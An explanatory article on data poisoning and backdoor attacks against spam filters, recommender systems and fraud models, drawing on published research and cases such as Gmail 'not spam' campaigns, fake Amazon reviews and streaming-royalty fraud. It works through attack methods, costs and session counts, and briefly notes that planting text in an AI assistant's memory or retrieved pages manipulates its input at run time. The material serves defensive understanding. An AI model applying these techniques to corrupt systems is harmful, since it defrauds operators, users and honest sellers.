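# Data poisoning and backdoors in spam filters, recommender systems and fraud models

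## How the three systems learn, and how their training data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters records in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Spam filters, recommender systems and payment-fraud models are natural targets because the companies that run them keep training them on data that strangers help to produce, such as mail and spam reports, clicks and reviews, and card payments. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attack to 2006, against security software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first on a spam classifier to 2008.

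Operators periodically retrain their models on newly collected records because the behavior being modeled keeps changing. Spammers change their wording, shoppers tire of last year's products and card thieves find new merchants. Much of learning theory, however, assumes that future data will look like the training data. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that a model that adapts to changing data gives an adversary the chance to influence how it changes. They added that a model that relies more on prior knowledge gives the attacker less influence but also adapts less to honest data.

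### What each system takes in and predicts

A spam filter uses a message's headers, text and often its links and attachments to predict whether it is spam. It learns from old messages, each labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, which had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then and can also classify a message as "unsure". They imagined an organisation that runs one filter for all its staff, trains it on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it perhaps once a week. This is a fair picture of spam filtering in general, though large mail services combine many more signals.

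A recommender system learns from records of who clicked, rated, watched or bought which item. It predicts how much a person will want each item they have not yet tried and ranks the items accordingly. It usually needs no separate labelling step, because the click or rating is itself the label. Recommenders also learn from similarities between users, so one account's activity can change what the system shows to people who have no connection to that account.

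A fraud model predicts the chance that a payment is fraudulent from fields such as the amount, the merchant, the country, the device and the recent activity on the card. The bank or merchant uses that prediction to approve or decline the payment within moments. The true answer arrives much later, if at all, because a cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it, which can take weeks. Until then, the payment looks legitimate in the records. An operator who retrains on last week's payments will therefore train on some frauds labeled "legitimate", even without an attack. If the operator waits for the labels to settle, the model learns from old fraud. Nobody disputes a payment that the system declined, so the operator may never find out whether it was fraudulent.

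### One record's path through the training loop

Spam filters, recommender systems and fraud models all learn through the same five-step loop. Someone submits a record, a person or an automated system labels it, the operator stores it, the next retraining uses it, and the new model's decisions affect what happens afterwards. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) opens with an imagined case that covers the whole loop. A company wonders why a supplier has stopped sending promotions, then finds them all in the spam folder. A rival of the supplier had been sending the company large amounts of spam that also contained the supplier's name, and the filter had learned to associate the name with spam.

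The rival can corrupt the spam filter's training data by sending it messages, which requires no more access than any other sender has. Nelson and colleagues allowed their attacker to write any message body but not the headers.

At the labelling step the message is correctly labelled "spam", so the rival doesn't have to deceive anyone about what it is. Nelson and colleagues describe how such mail gets into the training set. If the operator retrains on all mail, it is included automatically. If people label a training set by hand, it is included as spam. If the operator retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may still be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. An outsider with accounts on the service can also mislabel mail by pressing "not spam" on spam. An insider, say a contractor who reviews user reports, can mislabel records with far less effort per record.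 A supplier can also mislabel records if the operator buys its labels. Cinà and colleagues give the example of security firms that get malware labels from outside vendors.

Once the message is in storage, the outsider can no longer alter it, but staff with write access can change or delete stored records, even ones that are years old. Suppliers can affect the stored data through any outside dataset that the operator merges into it.

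Retraining gives insiders and suppliers further ways to corrupt a model. An insider can alter the code, the settings or the choice of records. A supplier may provide a pretrained model, which the operator then adjusts with its own data, or may run the whole training job for a fee. Cinà and colleagues note that a dishonest training service must return a model that scores well on the customer's private test data, or the customer will reject it.

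The filter then sends the supplier's next genuine promotion to the spam folder because it contains the poisoned name. Nelson and colleagues observe that the typical user rarely if ever looks there, so nobody corrects the error. If the operator also trains on the filter's own verdicts, the promotion enters the training data as another spam message bearing the supplier's name, and the rival can stop sending attack emails. The other two systems can also reinforce their own errors. In a recommender system, an item that fake clicks have pushed up the list gets real clicks because people now see it. In a fraud model's training data, a fraudulent payment that slips through counts as honest until somebody complains.

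### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

The rival's campaign is poisoning because it changes the training data. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes a real case in which spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to try to shift the line Gmail's filter draws between good and bad mail. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figures on whether any of them shifted that line.

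The three real cases of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve models that kept updating on whatever outsiders sent: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the Gmail filter, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. An attacker can easily get records into the training data of such systems, though getting in enough of the right ones is harder. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. That may be right for machine learning in general, but it is less reassuring for systems that learn this way.

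In an evasion attack, the attacker shapes an input so that an already trained model misjudges it, without altering the training data. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put a list of reputable domains in an invisible first part, which the filter would read but the recipient would not see. Evasion has to work again on each message, whereas poisoned records keep affecting the model as long as they stay in the training set. A single email can do both if it is written to fool the current filter so that it enters the training data for the next one.

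A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the standard example, recounted by Cinà and colleagues, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic sign classifier on data in which some images had a yellow sticker and a false label. The model recognised ordinary stop signs but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. The trigger could be a word in an email, an item in a user's history for a recommender, or a combination of field values for a fraud model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs, because the attacker must plant the association and then present the trigger.

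### How much poison, and which records

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the share of all training records that are poisoned. With *m* poisoned and *n* clean records, the rate is *m*/(*n* + *m*). Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to 10,000 clean ones, a rate of 101/10,101, or 1%. Some authors divide by the number of clean records instead. The two methods give nearly the same result at 1%, but when there are as many poisoned records as clean ones, the first gives 50% and the second gives 100%.

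The poisoning rate is a crude measure because it counts records and ignores their size. In one of the SpamBayes experiments, the attack messages made up 2% of the mail but contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (roughly, words) as the whole original dataset, because each message carried a long list of vocabulary. The rate also depends on how far back the operator's training data goes, so a published rate means little without the size of the training set. If an attacker gets 500 records in, they make up about 1% of a week's 50,000 messages but about 0.01% of five million messages collected over two years.

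Choosing the poisoned records well is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write *D* for the clean records, *P* for the poisoned ones, *f* for the model and θ for the parameters that training sets. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{P}\; G\big(\hat{\theta}(P)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat{\theta}(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D\cup P}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,y\big).$$

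The right-hand part is ordinary training. The defender looks for the parameters that minimize the total loss ℓ, the penalty for wrong predictions, over clean and poisoned records together, since the defender cannot tell them apart. In the left-hand part, *G* measures what the attacker wants from the finished model, such as how many legitimate messages it rejects or how high it ranks one product. The attacker can influence θ only by choosing *P*, within limits on how many records to send and what they may contain.

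This is hard because every candidate set of poison produces a different fitted model, so in principle the attacker has to retrain to score each attempt. Cinà and colleagues note that this can take a great deal of computation for the most advanced models. The attacker also usually lacks *D*. The common workaround is to train a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, on similar data. The attacker tests the poison on the surrogate, then sends it to the real system in the hope that it also works there.

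The best attack message against SpamBayes is easy to find without a surrogate, because the scores of different words do not interact and raising a word's score can never lower the score of a message that contains it. Nelson and colleagues concluded that this message contains every word that the target mail might use. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail sends a dictionary, and one who knows the exact message to be blocked sends its words.

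The formula treats training as a single event. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the same contest as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know which one, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting later inputs. The model is then trained and evaluated. In a pure evasion attack, the attacker uses only the second procedure. This game also covers only one batch of training, and they note that an attacker gains from adapting the procedure only when the data drift and the defender may want to retrain. Both conditions hold for all three systems here, so an attacker can send some records, watch what the next model does and adjust.

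### Classifying the attacks

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, and much of the later literature still uses their terms. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe or exploit the finished model. The second, the kind of harm, separates integrity attacks, which produce false negatives so that something hostile passes as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks (on one message or one customer) to indiscriminate ones (where any error will do), with no sharp line between them.

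Later papers often simplify the second axis to false negatives versus false positives. In the original 2006 scheme, an availability attack caused so many errors of both kinds that people would give up on the system. When Nelson and colleagues applied the scheme to spam two years later, the term came to mean an attack that makes the filter remove legitimate mail. This narrower meaning suits fraud models well, where the two errors are approving fraud and declining honest customers. A recommender ranks items instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so the equivalent errors are ranking an item too high or too low. In poisoning, a promotion attack aims to get a chosen message, item or payment accepted or ranked higher, while an availability attack aims to make the system reject legitimate ones or rank them lower.

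NIST's March 2025 taxonomy keeps the older scheme's integrity and availability objectives, as well as privacy, which Huang and colleagues had already added. In it, Vassilev and colleagues replace the terms "causative" and "exploratory" with training-time and deployment-time attacks, and list what the attacker controls. Two of their distinctions matter for mail, shops and banks. The first is between data poisoning, which works through training records, and model poisoning, in which a supplier tampers with the model itself. The second is between attackers who can set the labels on their records and those who cannot, whose attacks are called clean-label. This power over labels, or label influence, differs a good deal between the three systems. Planting text in an AI assistant's memory, or in web pages it retrieves while answering, is not training-data poisoning, because it changes the model's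 input at run time and not the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues list power over such outside material as "resource control", separately from "training data control".

The two schemes mostly match. Vassilev and colleagues classify the dictionary attack themselves, and the other entries in the table's last column follow from their definitions.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues' axes, as later papers apply them | NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
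|---|---|---|
| Reputable domains hidden in a spam message | Exploratory, integrity | Evasion |
| False "not spam" reports for one campaign | Causative, integrity, targeted | Targeted poisoning |
| Spam containing a whole dictionary | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Availability poisoning |
| Spam containing the words of a competitor's bid | Causative, availability, targeted | Targeted poisoning |
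| Planted trigger that gets fraudulent payments approved | Causative, integrity | Backdoor poisoning |

When an attacker poisons a filter to block a competitor's bids, Nelson and colleagues call it an availability attack because legitimate mail disappears. Under NIST's definitions it is an integrity violation, because the filter still works for everything except a few chosen messages. The difference matters in practice because Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring standard performance metrics will usually reveal availability poisoning, by which they mean indiscriminate poisoning that lowers accuracy overall. A filter that loses one competitor's bids and handles all other mail correctly would barely change those metrics.

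## What attackers gain and what poisoning costs them

Poisoned records take money or effort to produce, and most earn nothing by themselves. A spammer who presses "not spam" a thousand times, for example, hasn't sold anything yet. The attacker profits only if the next retraining changes the model and they can exploit the change before somebody reverses it. Attackers also have cheaper ways to make money from the same systems, so how much poisoning to expect depends partly on how its costs and returns compare with those of the alternatives.

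### What each attacker is after

Spammers earn only when someone reads a message and buys, so a filter that lets through twice as much of the same mail roughly doubles their income at no extra sending cost. Sellers, musicians and publishers want a higher place in a list because it brings sales, royalties or advertising views for as long as it lasts. Payment fraudsters want their charges to clear, and one approved payment can be worth hundreds of dollars, far more than a click. A stolen card stops working soon after its owner notices, but a poisoned fraud model would also approve charges on the next one. Researchers have used simulations on bank data to estimate how much fraudsters could take this way.

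Rivals in all three settings want a competitor to disappear, and that gain is harder to collect. If ten shops sell the same kettle and one of them buries another, the lost customers spread over the remaining nine, and the attacker gets perhaps a ninth of what the victim loses. Suppression pays much better when only two bidders compete for a contract. In Nelson and colleagues' example, an attacker poisons a filter to block a competitor's bid, and the effect needs to last only until the deadline. Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, so some people do look for ways to do this. He also gives revenge as a motive, which doesn't require the attack to break even, and describes 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to sink CNN's app in the app stores.

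Any of these attackers could also bribe an insider. A contractor who reviews spam reports or fraud cases can relabel records without buying fake accounts. An attacker should be willing to pay up to what the same result would cost without inside help. But the insider works under a real name, on a system that may log every change, and risks dismissal and prosecution. Access controls and logs therefore raise the price of a bribe even when they don't prevent all tampering.

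### A break-even rule

Let *g* be the attacker's gain per week, *T* the number of weeks the gain lasts, *C* the cost of accounts and records, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the size of the penalty. The attack pays on average if

$$gT > C + pF, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad T > \frac{C+pF}{g}.$$

A hypothetical seller buys 400 accounts at $2 each, for $800, and uses them to push a product up a shop's recommendations. The product sells 50 more units a week at a margin of $5, which earns the seller an extra $250 a week. Ignoring penalties, the seller recovers the $800 after 800/250 = 3.2 weeks, so the attack is profitable only if it lasts longer than that. A 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty adds $500 to the expected cost and moves the break-even point to 5.2 weeks.

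An operator can make the attack less profitable without catching the seller. Suppose it closes a fifth of the fake accounts each week and the seller has to replace them to keep the rank. Replacing them costs $160 a week, which cuts the weekly net gain to $90, so the seller needs almost nine weeks to recover the original $800. Making accounts more expensive also reduces the profit. Bursztein says limits on how much each account or internet address may do are a major reason black-market forums now routinely sell both. Attackers can still get around the limits, but they have to pay to do so.

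Poisoning differs from ordinary fake activity in two of these terms. The gain may start late, because the poison has no effect until the operator retrains the model, and it may end late, because the model can keep what it learned from accounts the operator has already closed. The attacker also can't be sure the poison will work. If the invented seller's attempt has a one-in-four chance of working, the expected gain is $62.50 a week and the break-even point is 12.8 weeks.

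Attackers try harder when an attack becomes more profitable. Bursztein recalls that when bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to mine it on the company's cloud with stolen cards, hijacked accounts and free trials. The higher bitcoin price was enough to attract them, without any change in the cloud's defences.

### Spam in 2008

The best-known measurement of what spam earns shows how much a spammer would gain from a weaker filter, although it doesn't directly concern poisoning. In March and April 2008, computer scientists infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed orders to the senders, and changed the links in the outgoing messages to lead to a replica of the advertised pharmacy. The replica logged anyone who clicked the checkout button and then displayed an error page.

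Over 26 days, the observed computers were instructed to send about 348 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted roughly 24% of them, but spam filters then caught nearly all of those. In the researchers' Gmail test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox. The replica site received 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, which would have brought in $2,731.88 at the prices shown.

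That is about $7.90 per million messages. By anecdotal reports, spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million, so a pharmacy that paid this rate would have lost around nine-tenths of its money. The researchers guessed that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves and sending the mail at cost. They estimated they had seen only 1.5% of the network, and that the whole campaign might bring in $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy business took its share.

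The same figures give a rough value for a successful promotion attack. If sales rise in proportion to the number of messages that reach inboxes, a spammer paying the retail rate would need about ten times as many to get through to break even. If delivery rose from one message in 15,000 to ten, the filter would still stop more than 99.9% of the campaign. A change that the operator might barely notice in the filter's overall accuracy could therefore make a losing business viable. The calculation covers only one campaign, though, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to others. Mail filtering and the products criminals sell by email have also changed a great deal since 2008.

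### Fake reviews on Amazon

The evidence on shops is better, because researchers could watch the purchase of fake reviews and what happened to the product afterwards. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The assistants identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked each product's ratings, reviews, price, sales rank and place in Amazon's search results, and collected reviews for 2,714 competing products for comparison.

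Anyone could find the market by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers counted about 23 active groups with some 16,000 members each, and sellers posted 568 requests a day in each group. The seller asked the reviewer to buy the product, leave five stars and then claim a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the refund is mostly covered by the price the reviewer paid, a fake review costs the seller mainly the product itself, plus fees. That is much more than $2 for a fake account, but the review comes from a real American customer with a purchase history.

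In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews nearly doubled and average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week, though some of the extra units went to the paid reviewers themselves. Because a before-and-after comparison can't establish what would have happened without the reviews, He and colleagues also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews, and concluded that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

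Amazon found many of the fakes, eventually deleting about 43% of the posted reviews for products that recruited reviewers, compared with 23% for the competitors. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, when the campaign had usually ended, since the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. If the invented seller's fake accounts earned $250 a week for 53 days, they would bring in about $1,890 for $800 spent. A 2024 US rule has since increased the penalties on paper by expressly banning the buying and selling of fake reviews.

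The weekly gain didn't hold steady either. After recruiting stopped, ratings and sales fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later. He and colleagues read this as a sign that many of the products were poor, and that sellers weren't just using fake reviews to get good new products noticed. Such a seller has reason to take the early profits and then perhaps start again with another product. Adding up weekly gains that shrink over time is therefore more realistic than multiplying one good week by *T*.

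One effect that did last was on keyword search. The products moved up in Amazon's results when recruiting began, and two months after it ended they had lost little of that improvement, even though sales were falling and Amazon was removing reviews. This is good evidence that the campaigns changed a ranking, but weaker evidence of poisoning in the strict sense, because outsiders can't see how Amazon computes search position. Either a model retrained on sales and reviews or a fixed formula that counts a product's past sales could produce such a lasting effect.

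### Michael Smith's fake listeners

The streaming case involved much more money but had an even weaker link to any learning system. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned and collected the royalties. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes the scheme and quotes Smith. In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts playing about 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

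Each account therefore earned about $3.18 a day. If a subscription cost $10 a month, the account would earn that back on the fourth day. Smith cut the cost further by buying family plans. According to the prosecutors, he put more than $1.3 million of royalties into debit cards between 2020 and 2023 to pay for accounts and keep the scheme going. By June 2019 he was making about $110,000 a month, of which two partners, the head of an AI music company and a promoter, each took 10%.

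He needed the AI company because too many plays of one song would have exposed him. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. The company eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of songs, so he could spread billions of plays across them. On YouTube Music's family plans in April 2023, his songs had 80.9 million streams, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*.

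A promotion attack would have done the opposite, concentrating plays on a few songs to push them up the charts and into other people's recommendations. Smith didn't need other listeners, because streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it in proportion to plays. If a pool holds $1 million and honest listeners play 99 million songs, one million fake plays take $10,000 out of it. The services' recommenders may well have trained on his bots' listening histories too, but the indictment describes false data entering a payment formula and doesn't show that any model changed.

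Smith's history also shows why "weeks undetected" is hard to define. A distributor warned him about suspicious plays in March 2018 and said in October that it would remove his music from all stores. In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he was committing fraud. He denied everything, and the scheme continued until 2024. His gains depended on how long any company kept paying him, so *T* should include those weeks even after the first company has detected the fraud.

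Spotify says it did much better than the other services. In a statement to the trade news site Music Business Worldwide, reported in the 2024 article *Spotify*, the company put Smith's takings from its service at about $60,000 of the $10 million then alleged. Spotify typically accounts for around half of all streams, so a proportional share would have been $5 million. The company presents the gap as proof that its controls worked, and they probably did reduce his income there. But Smith may also have moved his bots to services that were slower to detect them, in which case Spotify's controls sent some of the fraud elsewhere. The same article cites an estimate from Beatdapp that fake streams take around $2 billion a year from artists. Beatdapp sells fraud detection, so its estimate needs independent support.

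On October 6, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay almost $8.1 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months and the probation office for 24. Smith had pleaded guilty in March to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In Denmark, an appeal court raised another streaming fraudster's sentence from 18 months to 24 in February 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*.

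Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If a fraudster spends *C* to gain *G*, and a court takes back exactly *G* on conviction, which has probability *p*, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*G* − *C*. This stays positive until *p* exceeds 1 − *C*/*G*. With a gain of $8.1 million and the $1.3 million for accounts as the only cost, the chance of conviction would have to be above about 84%. Smith's other expenses would lower that threshold somewhat, but his was the first federal criminal case of its kind in the United States, so a fraudster starting in 2017 had little reason to expect a chance of conviction near that level. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from prison, along with controls that stop the payments early.

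### How common is poisoning?

Some researchers treat poisoning as a leading threat. Cinà and colleagues say that several sources confirm its use in practice. They also cite a 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues as finding that companies working with machine learning fear poisoning more than any other attack. But such a survey measures worry, and a company may reasonably fear poisoning most because it would be hard to notice and expensive to repair, even if the company has never encountered a case.

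The opposing view is that a sensible criminal will usually choose evasion or plain fraud. Evasion has the big practical advantage that the attacker can find out whether it works. Bursztein describes an "explosion" of underground services that test malicious files against every antivirus product before the customer sends them, and others that disguise the files and offer a warranty. Someone poisoning a spam filter or a recommender has to pay first, wait for the system to be retrained on a date that may be secret, and then try to work out from the outside whether it changed. Vassilev and colleagues' view that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world supports this argument.

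The money that has been measured also supports the second view. Storm's operators made sales by sending enormous amounts of mail, even though a filter caught almost all of it. Amazon's sellers bought stars that shoppers could see, and Smith took his income directly from a royalty pool. None of these schemes depended on a model learning something false. The clearest evidence of attackers targeting training itself is the false "not spam" reports sent to Gmail, but Bursztein doesn't say what the spammers earned from them.

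The worry is still reasonable, because successful poisoning is likely to be undercounted. Fraud that drains an account eventually produces an angry customer, and Smith's fraud produced figures that someone could compare with Taylor Swift's. A filter that has learned to trust one sender, or a fraud model that has learned to ignore one pattern, may produce no such signal. Nobody knows how large the undercount is, so the lack of court cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, but there is no basis for assuming they are everywhere.

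For the people who run these systems, the dispute matters less than it seems, because the same fake account can be used for both fraud and poisoning. A seller who buys 200 five-star reviews to impress shoppers also puts 200 false purchases into the shop's records. If the shop trains its recommender on those records, the false purchases become training data, whether or not the seller intended to poison the recommender. Plain fraud is probably much more common than deliberate poisoning, and it also produces a lot of false training data.

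## Promoting a chosen message or item with false approval

Someone who controls many accounts can use them to promote a message or an item with false approval. On a mail service, they mark the message "not spam" from each account. On a shop or streaming site, they use the accounts to rate, click, play or buy the item. The false approval is itself the label, so the harder part is getting enough of it into the training data without standing out.

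### "Not spam" reports at Gmail

Spammers can send a campaign to accounts they own, open the spam folder and report each copy as legitimate. A very simple filter might score a phrase by the share of training messages containing it that are labeled spam. If the campaign's phrase appears in 1,000 training messages, all labeled spam, it scores 100%. If the spammers' accounts get 600 of those labels changed, the score drops to 40%. The spammers only have to outvote honest users on their own campaign, which may be a tiny part of the service's mail, and they can gain more votes by sending themselves more copies.

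Bursztein doesn't disclose how many reports or accounts the spammers used in the four or more campaigns against Gmail in late 2017 and early 2018, what share of the training data they supplied, or whether any extra spam reached an inbox afterwards. He says that Google regularly saw such attempts from some of the most advanced spammer groups. The spammers may have kept trying because earlier attempts had worked, or because the reports took so little effort.

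The effect may have been limited, because Gmail's verdict at the time came from several systems, including a sender-reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier. False reports that shifted one classifier might have left the sender's bad reputation intact. Bursztein also advises operators not to give too much weight to users' corrections, and to cap what each user can contribute. However, these limits also weaken honest corrections, which operators rely on to detect when a filter is wrongly blocking a newsletter.

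### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Far more research exists on recommenders, mostly because anyone can download real ratings, add invented users and retrain a model. Companies rarely share data on attacks and detection, according to the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, so nearly all the evidence comes from such simulations.

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) shaped much of this work. Lam and Riedl, whose research group ran the film recommender MovieLens, called the invented users "shills" and distinguished attacks that push an item up from attacks that push it down, or "nuke" it. They attacked two kinds of nearest-neighbour recommender. A user-user system finds people whose past ratings resemble yours and predicts that you will like what they liked. An item-item system recommends films whose ratings resemble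 those of films you rated highly.

To push a film in a user-user system, a shill has to become a neighbour of many real people and then give the film the highest rating. Lam and Riedl assumed that the attacker couldn't see individual ratings but could learn broad statistics. In their simpler attack, each shill gave every film except the target a random rating, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1. The shills rated the whole catalogue because both algorithms discount a similarity based on only a few films in common. Lam and Riedl tried between 25 and 100 shills.

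Lam and Riedl made no attempt to hide their shill accounts, which rated every film in the catalogue and should have been easy to spot. They reasoned that if operators struggled to detect even this brute-force attack, the operators had good cause for concern. The Data Skeptic episode describes user-user systems as particularly vulnerable and item-item systems as much more expensive to attack. It says that as few as 500 fake profiles can affect a user-user system, but that number is hard to interpret without the size of the system.

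Lam and Riedl also argued that researchers should judge an attack by its effect on the list people see. A fake profile that raises the prediction for the 500th item doesn't matter to someone who only looks at the top ten. They cited earlier experiments by Cosley and colleagues, who found that people tend to rate items closer to the rating the recommender predicts for them. If that holds during an attack, some honest users will also submit inflated ratings, which will remain after the operator deletes the shills.

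### Optimised profiles for matrix factorisation

Many later recommenders don't compare users directly. In matrix factorisation, training gives each user *u* a short list of numbers *p*<sub>u</sub> and each item *i* a list *q*<sub>i</sub>, and the predicted rating is their product, *p*<sub>u</sub> · *q*<sub>i</sub>. It chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}}\big(r_{ui}-p_u\cdot q_i\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\lVert p_u\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big),$$

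where *r*<sub>ui</sub> is the rating the user really gave and λ controls a penalty on large numbers. One common method, alternating minimisation, holds the items' numbers fixed while it fits the users', then does the reverse, and repeats until the numbers settle.

Suppose there are only two tastes. Jazz fans have *p* = (1, 0) and metal fans have *p* = (0, 1). Four jazz fans and four metal fans have each given an album two stars, so, ignoring the penalty, the album's numbers are (2, 2). An attacker adds six accounts with convincing jazz histories, and each gives the album five stars. At the next fit, the first number becomes (4 × 2 + 6 × 5)/10 = 3.8, while the second stays at 2. The system then predicts 3.8 stars for every jazz fan, including thousands who have never heard of the album, and its prediction for metal fans is unchanged. The fake accounts' other ratings therefore determine whose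 recommendations change. If 400 jazz fans, rather than four, had honestly given the album two stars, the six fake accounts would have raised the prediction only to 2.04.

A real system fits dozens of numbers per user, and refits the users too, so the attacker can't work out the best profile by hand. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, treated finding it as a nested optimisation problem, as poisoning generally is. In attacks of this kind, the attacker fits the model with some fake ratings, calculates how a small change to each one would alter the result, changes the ratings in the direction that helps, and fits the model again. Li, Wang and colleagues solved the problem for two fitting methods, alternating minimisation and nuclear norm minimisation, and made the fake profiles resemble those of normal users.

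The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) sets out the goals they considered, which were to spoil predictions in general, to change them for chosen items, or to do a mixture of both. Writing *r̂* for the prediction before the attack, *r̂′* for the one after it and *t* for the item to be promoted, the mixture has the form

$$\mu_1\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{unrated}}\big(\hat r'_{ui}-\hat r_{ui}\big)^2+\mu_2\sum_u \hat r'_{ut}.$$

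A saboteur makes μ<sub>1</sub> large, but a seller who only wants to promote one product can set it below zero, so that disturbing other predictions counts against the attack. The optimisation then searches for profiles that raise the predictions for that product and leave the others unchanged, which gives the operator less to notice.

The attacker in this work knows the learning algorithm and all the data. Li, Wang and colleagues admit that this seems extreme but defend it as a way to find out how much damage a highly motivated attacker could do. The assumption is reasonable for testing a defence, since one that survives such an attacker should survive weaker ones, but it is less useful for estimating what a seller with 400 bought accounts could achieve.

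Lam and Riedl had pointed out that predicted ratings also aren't quite what a seller cares about. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes its poisoning attack as the first aimed at the top of a factorisation-based recommender's list. The attack uses influence functions to estimate how much particular training data affects the finished model, without fully retraining it for every candidate.

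### "Also viewed" lists

Some recommendation lists don't depend on ratings. "People who viewed this also viewed" can come from a table of joint views, which records how often the same visitor looked at both of two items. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked such lists on live services. On YouTube, a joint view meant that someone watched one video after another in the same browser session, with no account needed. A script that opens a popular page and then the target page therefore records a false joint view each time it runs. The model is little more than a set of counts, and the false views alter it for everyone who visits the page later.

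Suppose the last item on a page's "also viewed" list has 120 joint views with that page, and the attacker's item has 5. The attacker then needs 116 false sessions to take the last place. On a more popular page, where the last item has 40,000 joint views, the attacker needs 39,996 false sessions.

Real systems usually correct for popularity, since otherwise the same bestsellers would appear beside everything. Yang, Gong and Cai give the general score as

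$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)},$$

where *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of joint views and *w*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>j</sub> are the total views of the two items. Going by the companies' own publications, they say YouTube divided by *w*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>j</sub> and Amazon by its square root. On any one page *w*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the joint views and the candidate's own total.

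This correction makes the attack much cheaper for an obscure item. Say the attacker's item has 500 views in all. On the quiet page, the item in last place has 6,000 views, 120 of them joint, and on the popular page it has 400,000 views, 40,000 of them joint. Each false session adds one to both of the target's counts. The number of sessions the attacker needs is then:

| Score that decides the ranking | Quiet page | Popular page |
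|---|---:|---:|
| Joint views only | 116 | 39,996 |
| Joint views ÷ square root of the candidate's total views | 31 | 4,441 |
| Joint views ÷ the candidate's total views | 6 | 51 |

YouTube partly fixed this weakness by excluding items below a minimum popularity from the lists. An attacker can still reach the minimum by adding ordinary fake views, which takes some extra effort.

An attacker with a limited number of sessions also has to choose which pages to target. A thousand sessions, at 116 per page, would put the item on eight quiet pages, but one busier page might reach more people. Yang, Gong and Cai wrote this choice as a linear optimisation problem, maximising the number of people who would see the item within the session limit. They considered an attacker with inside knowledge of the whole table, one who could see the public lists and view counts (as on YouTube), and one who could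 see only the lists (as on eBay and Amazon).

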